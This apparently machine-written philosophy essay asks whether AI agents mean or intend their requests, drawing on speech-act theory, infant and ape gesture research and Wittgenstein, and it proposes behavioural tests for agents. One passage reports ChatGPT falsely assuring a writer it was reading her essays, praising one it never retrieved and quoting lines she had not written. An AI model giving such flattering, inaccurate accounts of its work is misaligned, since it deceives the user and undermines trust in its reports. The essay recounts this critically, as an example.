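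Stone and Stojnić use human examples to reject the claim that meaning requires a communicative intention. A speaker who says "tennis bat" when he meant "tennis racket" has said "bat", even though he did not intend to. They also imagine a doctor who means to text his child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm", and accidentally sends it to a nurse. The nurse, who gives a patient a test at four, can fairly say that she followed the doctor's instructions. She was wrong about what he meant, but right that the sentence had a meaning. Stone and Stojnić think that words get their meaning from their history of use and from the process that selects them, and that a language model can acquire words with that history from text. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, likewise argues that we should judge whether models use words meaningfully by theories of how language gets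 its content, rather than theories of how mental states get theirs.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that borrowing a word requires an intention to use it as others do. They quote Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon", likes it, and gives it to his pet aardvark, borrowing only the sound. But his use departs from everyone else's, unlike that of a model that regularly writes "Napoleon" in sentences about French campaigns. Some of the sentences Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss may be indeterminate when a model writes them with no context, but that is a poor reason to call "please do not run that script yet" meaningless in a conversation about a particular script.

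In Stone and Stojnić's main example, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT in 2025 to help her choose essays to show a literary agent, and it requested them by telling her to "just send over those pieces". She sent links. ChatGPT called one essay stunning without having retrieved it, and assured her that it was reading every word while quoting lines she had not written. Stone and Stojnić point out that this assurance can be false only if it has its ordinary meaning. The words asking for the essays also had their ordinary meaning, and Guinzburg understood them and complied, but ChatGPT then praised the essays without using them.

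If either exchange contained a request, it came from the model rather than the company that made the model. When a bank sends a form letter asking a customer to update her address, the bank is making a request, because people there decided what to ask for. Nobody at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, decided that ChatGPT should ask Guinzburg for her essays. Anthropic similarly says that Opus 3 does not speak on its behalf. Stone and Stojnić deliberately leave aside whether a chatbot itself means anything by its words.

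### Intentions about a hearer's mind

In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026), Tiehen grants that a model's words have their conventional meaning. He takes no position on whether models have intentions, but argues that they cannot have intentions about anyone's mental states. In his view, a speech act requires the speaker to intend that a hearer recognise the speaker's intention, so he concludes that models perform none.

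The argument begins with causation. According to church records from Murcia, in Spain, a day was 71% more likely to bring rain when the local church had held prayers for it during the month before. The economists who studied the records think that droughts explain this, because a drought leads people to pray and also tends to come before rain. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, "do(prayer)" means making people pray regardless of the weather, and

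P(rain | prayer) > P(rain)

does not imply

P(rain | do(prayer)) > P(rain).

Pearl holds that a system cannot learn to distinguish causation from correlation using correlations alone. It has to start with some causal assumptions, which standard language models do not have. Tiehen adds that theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states and use them to explain behaviour, is knowledge of causes, for example that fear makes people flee. If models cannot understand causes, they have no theory of mind. A person who asks a shop manager for a refund intends to make the manager act. In Tiehen's view, a chatbot that writes "Please God, make it rain" at all the right moments would have no idea that anyone might respond to its words, so it would not be praying.

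The argument is weakest where it applies Pearl's point about correlations to text. A register of prayers and rainfall contains only correlations, but the text that models learn from also contains people's statements about what causes what, and reports of experiments in which somebody intervened. An AI agent that changes a line of code, runs the build and sees it fail has itself intervened, and developers can train models on the results of such attempts. Pearl's point does not show that a system could learn nothing about causes from this material. Tiehen takes Pearl's view as a premise and acknowledges that some researchers are more optimistic about models' causal reasoning.

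Models also do well on tests of theory of mind. In one study that Tiehen describes, GPT-4 correctly answered 93% of questions about nested mental states, such as what one person thinks another wants a third to believe, with up to six levels of nesting. People answered 82% correctly. Tiehen replies that models may have learned how words such as "belief" and "desire" go together without learning how beliefs and desires cause behaviour. That is possible, but *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), which assesses replies of this kind, concludes that an alternative causal explanation of a model's behaviour does not conclusively rule out its having mental states. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) argues that much of the disagreement arises because it is unclear what it means to "have" a theory of mind. If it means answering as people do, some models have one, but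 Tiehen also requires a causal model of minds.

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues tested GPT-4o for such a causal model and concluded that it did not have one. This supports Tiehen's view of GPT-4o. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and if researchers have to test each system separately, a general argument cannot establish in advance that every language model will fail.

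Some evidence also suggests that models represent what a user is doing by sending a message. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) studied cases such as a person who shares a finished project hoping for recognition and receives a critique of the code. Kwon could decode the sender's intention from a model's activations several layers before it influenced the output, although three of the six models tested did not act on it by default. If this preprint by a single independent researcher holds up, it counts against Tiehen's picture of a model that sends out text without any inkling of an audience. Even so, a system could represent what its user wants without wanting anything from the user.

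Tiehen's conclusion also depends on how much a speech act requires of the speaker. He notes that on some theories an utterance is a speech act because it expresses the speaker's state of mind, as an avowal does on Bar-On's account, and that a speaker might express a state without having a concept of it. Such a theory explains the case of the one-year-old with the cup much better than Grice's does. If Grice's requirement is too strong for people, failing to meet it does not distinguish models from people. But a model might still not meet the weaker requirement, because "please do not run that script yet" would express a want only if the agent had one.

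### Whether a model wants anything from anyone

To be as generous to language models as he can, Frankish adopts Daniel Dennett's theory that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them predicts its behaviour in a way no other practical method can. By this standard he credits ChatGPT with millions of beliefs, including one about Balzac's wedding. But he sees no reason to credit it with a desire to inform or persuade anyone, because people have such desires as social creatures who need one another's help, and language models have no needs. In his view, they want only to play what he calls the chat game, producing replies that would be cooperative by the standards of human conversation, just as a chess computer wants to play chess.

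On this view, Opus 3's answer was a move in the chat game, because the cooperative reply to a question about preferences is to state some. ChatGPT's invitation to send the essays was another such move. The view also explains why ChatGPT could flatter Guinzburg without reading any of them.

The appeal to needs cannot support this view by itself, since Frankish attributes a desire to play chess to a machine that needs nothing. His test is whether a desire helps to predict behaviour. He admits that the chat game might also account for what people say, if their words were the only evidence. He credits people with further desires because what they say is connected with what they do outside the conversation. He was writing about chatbots, whose only behaviour was text, and AI agents now do much more. Suppose an agent asks the programmer for access to a folder, waits for her answer, and uses the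 files if she agrees. If she refuses, it looks for the same information elsewhere. One would expect this search from an agent that wanted the information, but not from one that only wanted to make suitable replies. By Frankish's standard, this is a reason to treat the agent as wanting what it asked for. The retirement interview provides no comparable reason, because Opus 3 writes its essays when Anthropic prompts it to, and would probably have written something else if prompted differently.

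Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, go much further and hold that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. In a passage that Stone and Stojnić quote, they say it can ask questions and give commands, and that its language reflects underlying beliefs and desires. They start from ordinary observations, such as ChatGPT's having understood a question, and reason that such an ability comes with a whole network of mental states.

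Much of their case consists of replies to sceptics. Predicting text does not make a model *just* a text predictor, any more than playing basketball makes Michael Jordan just a basketball player. Occasional bizarre answers do not show that a system has no mind, since children often give them too. Both replies are sound, and they answer someone who dismisses the agent's message about the script as mere autocomplete, but they do not show that the agent wanted the programmer to wait.

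Cappelen and Dever rely on what users observe as evidence that ChatGPT tells people things, but users can be wrong. Guinzburg was for a time willing to accept that ChatGPT was reading her essays. Cappelen and Dever could answer that she was wrong that ChatGPT had read them but right that it had told her so. Their critics, however, dispute whether ChatGPT tells anyone anything or merely produces sentences with the right meaning. Stone and Stojnić complain that Cappelen and Dever's book does not explain what a communicative intention would be in a system like ChatGPT. Without an explanation, nobody can check whether a particular model had such an intention when it wrote a particular sentence.

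The programmer still has to decide whether to run the script. The message may give her a good reason to wait even if nobody is requesting anything, because an agent may have read the script, found that it deletes something, and produced those words as a result. She can look into that as she would look into a warning light. A request normally gives a further reason to wait, which is that someone wants her to, but she can't yet be sure that anyone does. Anthropic was in the same position with Opus 3. The model's words could mean what a request means, and the company could treat them as a request and grant it without knowing whether anyone had made one. It could leave that question open because a newsletter takes few resources, and Anthropic says that models' preferences are worth acting on at least when doing so takes few resources. If the model had asked Anthropic to stop building its successors,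 the company would have had much more reason to find out whether anyone was asking.

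## How adults and researchers recognise an infant's request as intended

A one-year-old in a high chair leans towards a cup on the kitchen counter, opens and closes her hand, and whines. Her father hands her the cup. He takes her to have asked for it, but she may simply have tried to grab it and complained when she couldn't reach it. She can't tell him which. Psychologists face the same difficulty, and since the 1970s they have looked for signs of intention that don't depend on the child saying what she meant. Unlike the child, an AI agent can write "I meant the other script", but the programmer who reads this doesn't know whether the agent intended anything.

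Liszkowski (2014), in *Two sources of meaning in infant communication*, argues that infants make themselves understood through the activity that precedes a gesture and the way they make it. A child who points at a cup after eating something salty probably wants a drink. If her father has just been looking for the cup, she may be showing him where it is. Linguists who used such circumstances to decide what a child meant called the method "rich interpretation". Bruner (1985), in *The Role of Interaction Formats in Language Acquisition*, recalls that researchers had argued over the method a decade earlier and had since come to take it for granted.

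Some early schemes for classifying children's utterances counted the adult's response as part of the evidence for what the child meant. This is circular, because a father who hands his daughter a cup is acting on his own guess that she asked for it, so his action is not independent evidence that he guessed correctly. Researchers needed signs in the child's own behaviour.

### Using an adult to get something

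In *The acquisition of performatives prior to speech*, Bates, Camaioni and Volterra (1975) followed three infants in Italy and described their communication in terms of Austin's speech act theory. Casillas and Hilbrink, in *Communicative act development*, say this theory gave child-language researchers their first tools for separating the form of an utterance from its meaning. A newborn's cry brings a parent, but the newborn need not intend that. Towards the end of the first year, before they use words, infants start to point, show and give in order to affect an adult. A child is therefore doing something like asking before she can say anything, whereas a language model can produce the words of a request from the outset, and people wonder whether it is asking.

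In the best-known episode, thirteen-month-old Carlotta sat in a corridor outside the kitchen. She called to her mother, and when her mother came, Carlotta twisted round to look towards the kitchen. Her mother carried her in. Carlotta pointed at the sink, and her mother gave her a glass of water, which Carlotta drank eagerly.

Bates and her colleagues called gestures like these proto-imperatives, because the child uses an adult to get an object. In a proto-declarative, the child uses an object to get an adult's attention, by showing it or pointing at it. Several behaviours suggest that the child is making either gesture on purpose. She looks back and forth between the adult and the object. If nothing happens, she repeats the gesture, makes it bigger or adds a sound. Over the months, the gesture is also reduced to a signal. A child who is trying to grab a cup stretches as far as she can, but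 a child who is asking for it may only open and shut her hand, which could never get the cup by itself.

These features are good evidence that the child intends her father to do something, as the first clause of Grice's analysis requires, but they don't show that she intends him to recognise what she wants. A man at a vending machine also looks from the buttons to the crisps and presses harder if nothing drops, without intending the machine to recognise what he wants. *Infant Pointing*, by Southgate, van Maanen and Csibra, describes the traditional view that an infant making a proto-imperative exploits adults as "social tools", needs no idea of their mental states to do so, and at first may not be communicating at all.

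### Parents who ask for more

The father with the cup guessed and complied. Parents often do more than that. They and their infants work out what the infant wants through routines that Bruner studied and called formats. A format is a small exchange with rules, such as peekaboo or looking through a picture book. Each partner's move depends on the other's last move, and a recognisable event ends the exchange. The partners need not have the same goal. At first only the adult knows how the exchange should go, so she runs both sides until the child can manage his own.

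Bruner, Roy and Ratner followed the requests of a boy named Richard. He first asked for nearby objects he could see, by pointing and later by saying a name with a particular intonation. He then asked for objects he couldn't see, by indicating their direction or where his family usually kept them. When he waved towards the refrigerator, his mother asked what he wanted in it. Requests for help with an action came last. They are harder because the child has to work out which part of a task he can't do, then convey that he wants help, what kind of help, and with what object.

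At 20 months, Richard made these requests one piece at a time. He would call his mother or name something. If she showed that she knew he wanted help but not what kind, he added a second element, usually the place. He might then add a verb for the action, and he continued until she understood. By 22 months, she had lost patience with this. "No, Richard, tell me what you want first," she said, and he produced one of his first three-word sentences, combining "Mummy", the action he wanted from her and the object he wanted it done to. Bruner describes her as insisting on a condition of proper requests, that the speaker should disclose the whole intention in advance. In *Child's Talk* (1983), he adds that mothers expected a request to reflect real need, and might withhold help if they thought the child could manage without it. The conditions parents place on requests thus parallel Searle's.

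Richard's additions are better evidence of an intention than his first call. A boy who wanted nothing in particular would have had no reason to reject one kind of help and specify another. Because his additions led to a single outcome, he probably had it in mind from early on. But Bruner also says that the adult helps keep the child's goal steady against distraction and gives him fewer choices to make. On Bratman's account, an intention resists reconsideration. If Richard's mother supplied some of that resistance by keeping the toy cupboard as the topic while he looked out of the window, an observer who saw him return to the cupboard would credit him with steadiness that was partly hers.

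Mothers also guess wrong. In *"I Beg Your Pardon?"* (1986), Roberta Golinkoff studied lunchtime exchanges between mothers and infants who could not yet talk. A mother might offer a banana to a child who was pointing at the counter. The child would push it away and point again, perhaps with a louder noise or a different gesture, and the mother would try something else. Golinkoff called this the negotiation of failed messages and took it as a sign that the infants had meant something by the failed message. Carlotta's mother guessed right, but a mother who guesses wrong gives the child a chance to reject one outcome and accept another.

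In 1990 Marilyn Shatz and Laura O'Reilly argued that a young child's responses to misunderstanding may show only a conversational skill that gets her what she wants, not an interest in what the other person has understood. A child who points at her cup on the counter and is handed a banana has good reason to try again, even if she sees her mother only as a means of getting the cup. In everyday life a child who is misunderstood nearly always fails to get what she wants, so observing more ordinary requests would not have shown which explanation was right.

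### Wanting the toy and wanting to be understood

To test whether a child wants only an object or also wants to be understood, an experimenter can have an adult misunderstand her request and then grant it by accident. Helen Shwe and Ellen Markman did this with two-and-a-half-year-olds in 1997. Suppose a child asks for a ball. The adult can understand or misunderstand her, and in either case can give her the ball or withhold it. If she wants only the ball, she should keep trying until she gets it and then stop, whatever the adult thinks she asked for. If she also wants to be understood, she should correct a misunderstanding even after she gets the ball. If the adult understood her but refused, she may be annoyed but has nothing to correct.

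Grosse, Behne and colleagues (2010), in *Infants Communicate in Order to Be Understood*, developed this design for younger children and tested them at 18, 24 and 30 months. At every age, children repaired a request if the adult had misunderstood it but not if the adult had understood it, whether or not they got the object. They also adjusted the repair according to whether the adult had mistaken which object they meant or what they were trying to do in communicating.

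This is strong evidence against the view that toddlers only want results, although that view can still explain each finding separately. The child with the ball may correct the adult because she fears that an adult who thinks she wanted a sock will take the ball away again. Or she may correct names out of habit, since parents spend a lot of time teaching them. When Richard's mother looked at books with him, for example, she would get his attention, ask "What's that, Richard?", confirm his answer and praise him. The child who is refused may go quiet because an adult who has said no rarely changes her mind. But this view needs three explanations for a pattern that one explanation covers, and a habit of correcting names does not account well for a child who changes her response when the adult gets the object right but the child's purpose wrong.

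The results also bear on the earlier suspicion that Grice's analysis requires too much of a small child. At 18 months children appear to satisfy its second clause, since they want the adult to recognise what they want. Southgate and colleagues find no convincing evidence that infants of about twelve months intend the other person to know that they are communicating, as well as what they are communicating. They suggest asking whether the infant would be content if the adult found the missing object or noticed the interesting event without realising that the infant had pointed it out. If so, the infant wanted only that effect on the adult, however it came about.

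Csibra's *Recognizing Communicative Intentions in Infancy* distinguishes an informative intention, to affect what someone thinks or notices, from a communicative intention, to make the informative intention plain to them. People can have an informative intention and hide it, as the man with the dripping tap did. Csibra says it is not easy to test whether an infant's early pointing also carries a communicative intention.

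Researchers have tested whether older children intend others to recognise their intentions by giving them a reason to hide that. In *Three-Year-Olds Hide Their Communicative Intentions in Appropriate Contexts* (2013), Grosse, Scott-Phillips and Tomasello told children aged three and five that an adult was looking for a toy but wanted to find it by herself. The children often made the toy easier to see and concealed that they were doing it. A child who can hide this intention when the situation calls for it presumably has some grasp of it when she shows it. A father whose one-year-old seems to want a cup has no such evidence. He may be right that she wants the cup, and even that she wants him to see that she wants it, but the signs available at her age support the first guess far better than the second.

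### How toddlers understand other people's requests

Most everyday requests are based on two assumptions, that the hearer will help if it is not too much trouble and that the speaker will not ask for something she could easily do herself. Grosse, Moll and Tomasello (2010), in *21-Month-olds understand the cooperative logic of requests*, tested whether toddlers rely on these assumptions when they are the ones being asked.

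The 48 German-speaking children in the study were about 21 months old, with 16 in each of three conditions. An experimenter showed each child a toy that needed a second part, such as a torch and a battery. She had two batteries that looked the same, but only one made the torch work, so the child learned that the choice of battery mattered. A second experimenter then put one battery on the table where the first experimenter was sitting and the other on a table out of her reach. The first experimenter held the torch, looked towards both batteries from under a visor that hid her eyes, and said, "Give me the battery, please!"

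When the experimenter's hands were free, she could have picked up the nearer battery herself, so a cooperative listener should infer that she wanted the distant one. In a second condition she held the torch in one hand and a basket in the other, so she could not easily pick up either battery and could have been asking for either. In a third she asked for nothing and encouraged the child to take a battery for herself. Children chose the distant object in 49% of trials on average when the experimenter's hands were free, and in 23% in each of the other two conditions. Both differences were statistically significant (p = .013 for each).

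Children choosing at random would also have gone to the distant table about half the time, so the 49% is meaningful only by comparison. Children preferred the nearer object when they had no reason to do otherwise, probably because it was next to both the experimenter and the toy it belonged to. Seeing that the experimenter could reach it partly overcame that preference. The researchers also checked whether parents, who sat more than two metres from the tables, had steered the children. In a sample of 18 children, they looked at trials in which the child changed direction on the way, a change the parent could not have caused. In those trials, children chose the distant object 67% of the time when the experimenter's hands were free and 30% when they were full.

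Shatz proposed that young children respond to requests by acting on familiar words in a familiar setting, without considering what the speaker has in mind. Grosse, Moll and Tomasello reply that the hands-free and free-choice conditions looked nearly identical. The experimenter's palm faced up in one and down in the other, and a few of her words differed. But those words included the difference between "give me" and "take", which a 21-month-old may well know, and this weakens the reply. The contrast with the basket condition is stronger evidence, since the experimenter made the same request there. But she also announced that she was coming over and held out a basket, so the child had other cues besides her full hands.

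Other experiments have had different results. In a doctoral thesis, Donnellan investigated whether toddlers would pretend not to hear a parent's request, which would suggest that they knew the request worked by being recognised. Parents reported such pretending from 18 months, but Donnellan could not demonstrate it in an experiment. Toddlers also did not respond differently to a person who ignored someone's request and a person who failed to notice it. The tests may have been too insensitive to detect a difference. Still, if toddlers firmly understood how requests depend on recognition, we would expect to see evidence of it in more than one kind of task.

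### The signs that primatologists use

Apes raise the problem of the wordless child in a purer form, since they will never learn to say what they meant. (The later history of apes whose trainers taught them signs has its own lessons for research on AI.) Primatologists took over much of what Bates and her colleagues had looked for and made it into criteria for deciding whether an animal makes a gesture intentionally. The animal should:

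- direct the gesture at a particular audience, for example by looking at it or by waiting for a response;
- take account of the audience's attention, as a chimpanzee does if it holds out an arm to a companion who is looking and taps one who has turned away;
- persist if nothing happens;
- elaborate, by changing the gesture or adding another, if repetition fails;
- stop once it has what it apparently wanted.

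None of the criteria on the list requires the signaller to intend that its audience recognise its intention. Townsend, Koski and colleagues study intentional communication in animals without this requirement, as their title, *Exorcising Grice's ghost*, indicates. Observers can apply the criteria to a film of two chimpanzees and compare their answers. Each criterion also rules out a simpler kind of behaviour. An alarm call that a frightened animal gives whether or not anyone is nearby fails the first criterion, and a fixed reaction that continues to its end once started fails the last.

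Erica Cartmill and Richard Byrne combined several criteria in a 2007 experiment with captive orangutans. A person stood in front of each orangutan with a food it liked and one it didn't much care for. When the person handed over all of the food they liked, the orangutans stopped gesturing. When they received only half of it, they mostly repeated the gestures they had already used, as if these had nearly worked. When they received the other food instead, they abandoned those gestures and tried others.

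An animal that was merely frustrated might have gestured more when it got less, but it would have had no reason to repeat its gestures in one case and change them in the other. The orangutans' gestures therefore depended on how far the person seemed to have understood. But every misunderstanding in the experiment also deprived them of food, as at Golinkoff's lunches. The experiment did not include the case that made the difference with toddlers, in which the person misunderstands but hands over the right food anyway. Without that case, the criteria show only that an animal uses gestures flexibly to get something from someone. That is enough for a request in an undemanding sense, and a one-year-old's reaching may be no more than that.

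### Whether the infant has the intention first

Researchers who agree about what infants do still disagree about what it means. On the rich reading, the infant already has the intention that adults find in her gesture, and she learns better ways to express it as she grows up. Southgate and colleagues describe a version that Tomasello, Carpenter and Liszkowski put forward in 2007, in which twelve-month-olds who point understand that other people have minds, refer to things much as adults do, and point in order to help or to share their interest. One piece of evidence is that infants point out an object to an adult who hasn't seen where it went, and show no sign of wanting it themselves.

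Liszkowski, Carpenter and colleagues (2004), in *Twelve-month-olds point to share attention and interest*, tested whether infants point in order to share by varying how an adult reacted when they pointed. Infants were not satisfied when the adult paid attention to them but ignored what they had pointed at. Southgate and colleagues accept this as evidence that pointing refers to something, and note that misunderstood infants will point at the intended object again.

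Southgate and colleagues question whether infants point to inform adults or share interest with them. They suggest that an infant may point to ask a question, wanting the adult to name the object, show how it works or react to it so that the infant can learn. In one of the experiments they discuss, a puppet came out of a window each time the adult turned her head, and infants afterwards pointed to the window. On the rich reading, the infants were telling the adult about the puppet or sharing their interest in it. But the timing could have led them to think that the adult had made the puppet appear, and they could have been asking her to do it again. Southgate and colleagues add that infants hardly ever pointed in another experiment, in which an adult had a false belief about where an object was but had not first engaged with them. If infants simply wanted to help people who lacked information,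 we would expect them to have pointed there too.

On this lean reading, a pointing infant is still making a kind of request, but for information rather than an object. A father may hand his daughter a cup when she wanted to know what it was called. The dispute is about which intention she has, and it shows that it is much easier to establish that a gesture is purposeful than to identify its purpose.

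Lev Vygotsky departed further from the rich reading by suggesting that pointing begins as a failed grasp. A child reaches for an object that is too far away, and her hand stays in the air. Her mother takes this to mean that she wants the object and fetches it. At that stage the movement has meaning only for the mother, since the child is just reaching. After many repetitions, the child begins to direct the movement at her mother, and it shrinks into a gesture. On this view, the child takes over the gesture's meaning from other people. Bruner quotes Vygotsky's phrase for the adult's part in such learning, a "loan of consciousness" that lasts until the child can do without it.

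Jeremy Carpendale and Charlie Lewis have developed this into a general account of how children come to understand minds. On their view, infants take part in routines, find out what their movements lead other people to do, and in this way come to intend those effects, rather than starting with private intentions and then looking for ways to transmit them. A baby whose father often picks her up may at first lift her arms only as part of being picked up. If he starts to respond to lifted arms, she can learn to lift them to bring him over.

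Vygotsky's story about grasping may well be wrong in its details. A pointing finger doesn't look much like a hand trying to grab something, and infants also point at aeroplanes. The broader account is harder to test, because every infant old enough to make a request has already had months of adults responding to her. The repair experiments cannot settle whether it is right. An 18-month-old who already has the ball and still corrects an adult's misunderstanding evidently wants to be understood, but she might have brought that wish to her first exchanges with adults or acquired it through months of them. Shatz and O'Reilly's objection is therefore much weaker for children of that age, while Carpendale and Lewis can accept the result without changing their view.

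Evidence from newborns favours some innate preparation, at least for recognising that one is being addressed, which is a different ability from addressing someone else. Csibra reports that three-day-olds prefer a photograph of a face looking straight at them to one looking away, and that no infant in the experiment showed the opposite preference. He argues that infants treat eye contact, the sing-song voice adults use with babies, and responses timed to their own behaviour as signals that someone is addressing them. They can recognise this before they have any idea what the person wants to convey, as a traveller can tell that a stranger is speaking to him in a language he doesn't know.

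Differences between cultures help show what the adult contributes. Bruner mentions the Kaluli of Papua New Guinea, who show their infants things more than they interact with them in the way he had observed. He supposes that all cultures arrange early exchanges in some way that lets a child see how language works. If children become competent at asking under such different arrangements, they do not need the particular questions that Richard's mother asked him. They may still need someone to respond to them in some regular way, but even that would be a claim about where such intentions come from. A child who has learned to intend things through other people may later have intentions that nobody responds to or asks about.

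### From infants to AI agents

Each of these signs is evidence because a child or an ape without the relevant intention would seldom show it. A toddler who cared only about getting a ball would have little reason to correct an adult's misunderstanding once she had the ball, and she has not read thousands of conversations in which people make such corrections. Her correction can therefore be strong evidence that she wants to be understood. A language model has been trained on such conversations, so it may correct a misunderstanding without wanting to be understood. If it would do so in 90% of cases without that desire and 95% with it, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06, and the correction is very weak evidence of the desire.

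The experiment with the misunderstood request can be adapted fairly directly to an AI agent. Suppose an agent writes "please do not run that script yet" because the script will delete a log the agent is still using. The programmer replies that she will leave the backup script alone, which is the wrong script, but the agent can see that a scheduling rule has blocked both scripts until evening, so it already has what it asked for. If it still tells her which script it meant, it has done what the 18-month-olds did. To test whether this correction is evidence of a prior intention, she could repeat the exchange with a prefill, writing into the agent's turn a request that the agent would have been unlikely to write. If the agent corrects misreadings of her words as readily as misreadings of its own, its corrections show that it keeps a conversation consistent, and they are no evidence of an intention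 that preceded the request.

She could learn more by refusing. If she says she understands but will run the script anyway, the agent has no misunderstanding to correct. An agent that only produces suitable replies can accept this and do nothing more. One that wanted to keep the log might also save a copy before the script runs, if it has permission. Text contains examples of that too, and developers may have trained the agent to protect files, but the agent would still have to connect its request with an action outside the conversation. The tests in the table are more informative when passing them requires such action rather than just a well-chosen sentence.

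| Sign in infants or apes | Test for an AI agent | What text training could supply without the intention |
|---|---|---|
| Directs the gesture at someone | Let it write to several people, only one of whom can grant the request, and see whom it asks | Many examples of messages to the right person; in an ordinary chat every reply goes to the user anyway |
| Takes account of attention | Show it that the programmer has not opened the chat, and see whether it waits or tries another channel | Phrases such as "in case you missed this", and accounts of people who telephone when an email gets no answer |
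| Persists | Leave the request unanswered while other work continues | The follow-up message, a stock form of office writing |
| Elaborates | Reply as if the request were half clear, and see whether it adds the missing half or repeats itself | Conversations in which people add detail when someone asks "which one?" |
| Stops when satisfied | Grant the request without saying so, and see whether it checks and stops asking | Thanks and silence once the transcript says that someone has granted the request; less help when the agent must look for itself |
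| Uses what it asked for, as Carlotta drank the water | Supply the file it requested and record whether it opens the file and works from it | A convincing statement that it has read the file, like ChatGPT's praise of essays it had not retrieved |
| Corrects a misunderstanding even after getting the object | Misread the request but bring about what it asked for; repeat with a prefilled request | Written dialogue full of such corrections, and a trained habit of correcting users' mistakes |
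| Does not repair a request that the hearer understood and refused | Restate the request accurately and decline it | Polite acceptance of a refusal, whether or not anything was at stake |
| Asks only for help it needs | Give it the means and the permission to do the task itself, and see whether it still asks | General rules about when to ask, learned from instructions and advice |
| Reads another person's request in the light of her needs | Make an ambiguous request that has one reading the user could easily carry out herself | Knowledge of how people ask for help, which does not require the agent to want anything |

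## Whether a stated intention must be open to challenge and confirmation

A programmer who wants to know whether her AI agent meant "please do not run that script yet" can misread the request on purpose, refuse it, or ask what it was for. If she had no such way to test the request, the evidential claim implies that she could not find out whether the agent meant it, and the constitutive claim implies that there would be no intention behind it.

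### Why an intention might need other people

Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a man who writes "S" in a diary whenever he has a certain sensation. The man has no outward sign to identify the sensation by, and has only concentrated on it once and told himself that "S" stands for it. *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments* explains that a word has a meaning only if some uses of it are correct and others are not. The diarist can check a use of "S" only against his own impression that it is right, so in Wittgenstein's words "whatever is going to seem right to me is right". His uses of "S" therefore can't be correct or incorrect, and "S" has no meaning.

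The same reasoning seems to apply to intentions. Suppose a man says on Monday that he intends to paint the kitchen by Friday. On Friday the kitchen is unpainted, and he says he had intended to leave it alone. If his latest statement always determines what he intended, nothing he does could fail to fulfil his intention. But an intention that any conduct would fulfil doesn't settle what to do, so it isn't an intention. His wife can supply a standard for whether he did what he intended, because she heard him on Monday and can tell him that he has changed his story.

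Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein makes the community essential to meaning. On this reading, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*, people may say that a speaker means something specific by a word if they can observe, in enough cases, that she uses it as they do. Other commentators think language need only be capable of being shared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* lists this disagreement among many about what Wittgenstein's private language argument was meant to prove.

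Robert Brandom extends the social account from words to states of mind. He holds that a person who asserts something takes on a commitment that other speakers track and can ask her to justify. *Action Norms and Practical Reasoning* distinguishes cognitive commitments from practical ones, which are commitments to act. It explains believing as acknowledging a cognitive commitment and intending as acknowledging a practical one. Brandom holds that these commitments are social statuses, which exist because members of a community treat one another as having them. On this account, someone who intends to paint the kitchen is acknowledging a status that could not exist without other people.

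Geurts (2017), in *Making Sense of Self Talk*, likewise treats speech as a way of taking on commitments, by which he means obligations rather than feelings of resolve. If Mel promises Don that she will bring him his newspaper, she is committed to him to do so, and he may plan on having it. The commitment binds her even if she was insincere. Commitments can also arise by accident. Someone who raises her hand at an auction to wave away a fly has made a bid, and if she explains the mistake, she is trying to get out of a commitment she already has.

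Schlangen (2025), in *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, uses this approach to argue that chatbots cannot make assertions. Anyone who asserts something can expect to be asked to justify it, and a listener who repeats the claim can refer doubters back to the original speaker. Speakers can also be penalised for false assertions, with anything from other people's annoyance to loss of status or even freedom. In Schlangen's view, a speaker whom nobody can penalise has made no commitment, and only an individual with reasons to care for itself can be penalised. A chatbot has an owner, and its operators can restore it from a backup. Users can abandon a model that answers badly, and its developer can retrain it, but he thinks this provides only "some semblance of accountability". He concludes that chatbots only imitate assertion, and that the imitation may change what people believe but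 doesn't entitle them to rely on it. He acknowledges that other philosophers have classified chatbots as "proto-asserters".

If Schlangen is right, the programmer's agent commits itself to nothing when it writes "I will delete the test files", but it might still intend to delete them. A toddler heading for the biscuit tin has no standing to assert or promise anything, yet few people would doubt what he intends. The constitutive claim follows from Schlangen's conclusion only if one adds Brandom's premise that intending is itself a social status.

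### Intentions that nobody hears about

Geurts does not accept that premise, although he too explains intentions as commitments. People make commitments to themselves. If Don tells himself that he will mow the lawn today, he can plan on being busy for an hour, just as Mel could plan on his being busy if he had told her. Geurts calls a commitment "telic" if its content is a goal, and holds that telic commitments to oneself are intentions in Bratman's sense. If C(a, b, p) means that a is committed to b to act in accordance with p, then Don's intention has the form C(a, a, p), which lacks the second person that the constitutive claim requires.

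Don can release himself from such a commitment whenever he likes, which seems to raise the diarist's problem again. Geurts admits that private commitments are weaker than social ones for this reason, but points out that someone who cancelled them all could not plan. Don also has a standard that the diarist lacked, because if he tells himself on Sunday that he has mown the lawn, he can check by looking at the grass. Deamer (2020), in *Why Do We Talk To Ourselves?*, disagrees with Geurts about the fundamental purpose of self-talk, but accepts that it can create commitments.

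Geurts also mentions Washoe, a chimpanzee whom Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught to sign. They often saw her creeping towards a forbidden part of the yard while signing "quiet" to herself. If that was a plan, she had good reason not to share it.

People can also have intentions that they do nothing about. Davidson (1978) describes someone who intends to build a squirrel house without having deliberated or decided to, and who may never do anything towards building it. Davidson calls this pure intending. Some philosophers deny that it occurs. George Wilson argues that a person who intends something is already doing something about it, even if he is only biding his time or keeping track of opportunities (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). But a plan to blink at three o'clock tomorrow seems to need no preparation. And even if biding one's time counts as action, an observer could not distinguish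 someone who is doing it from someone with no plans.

Other intentions persist when people question them, but the questioning doesn't confirm them. A woman who has decided to resign in the spring may tell every colleague who asks that she is staying. Her answers are evidence against her actual intention, which shows only in what she does, such as passing up a training course and starting to save money. Colleagues who don't know about the savings can't confirm that she intends to leave.

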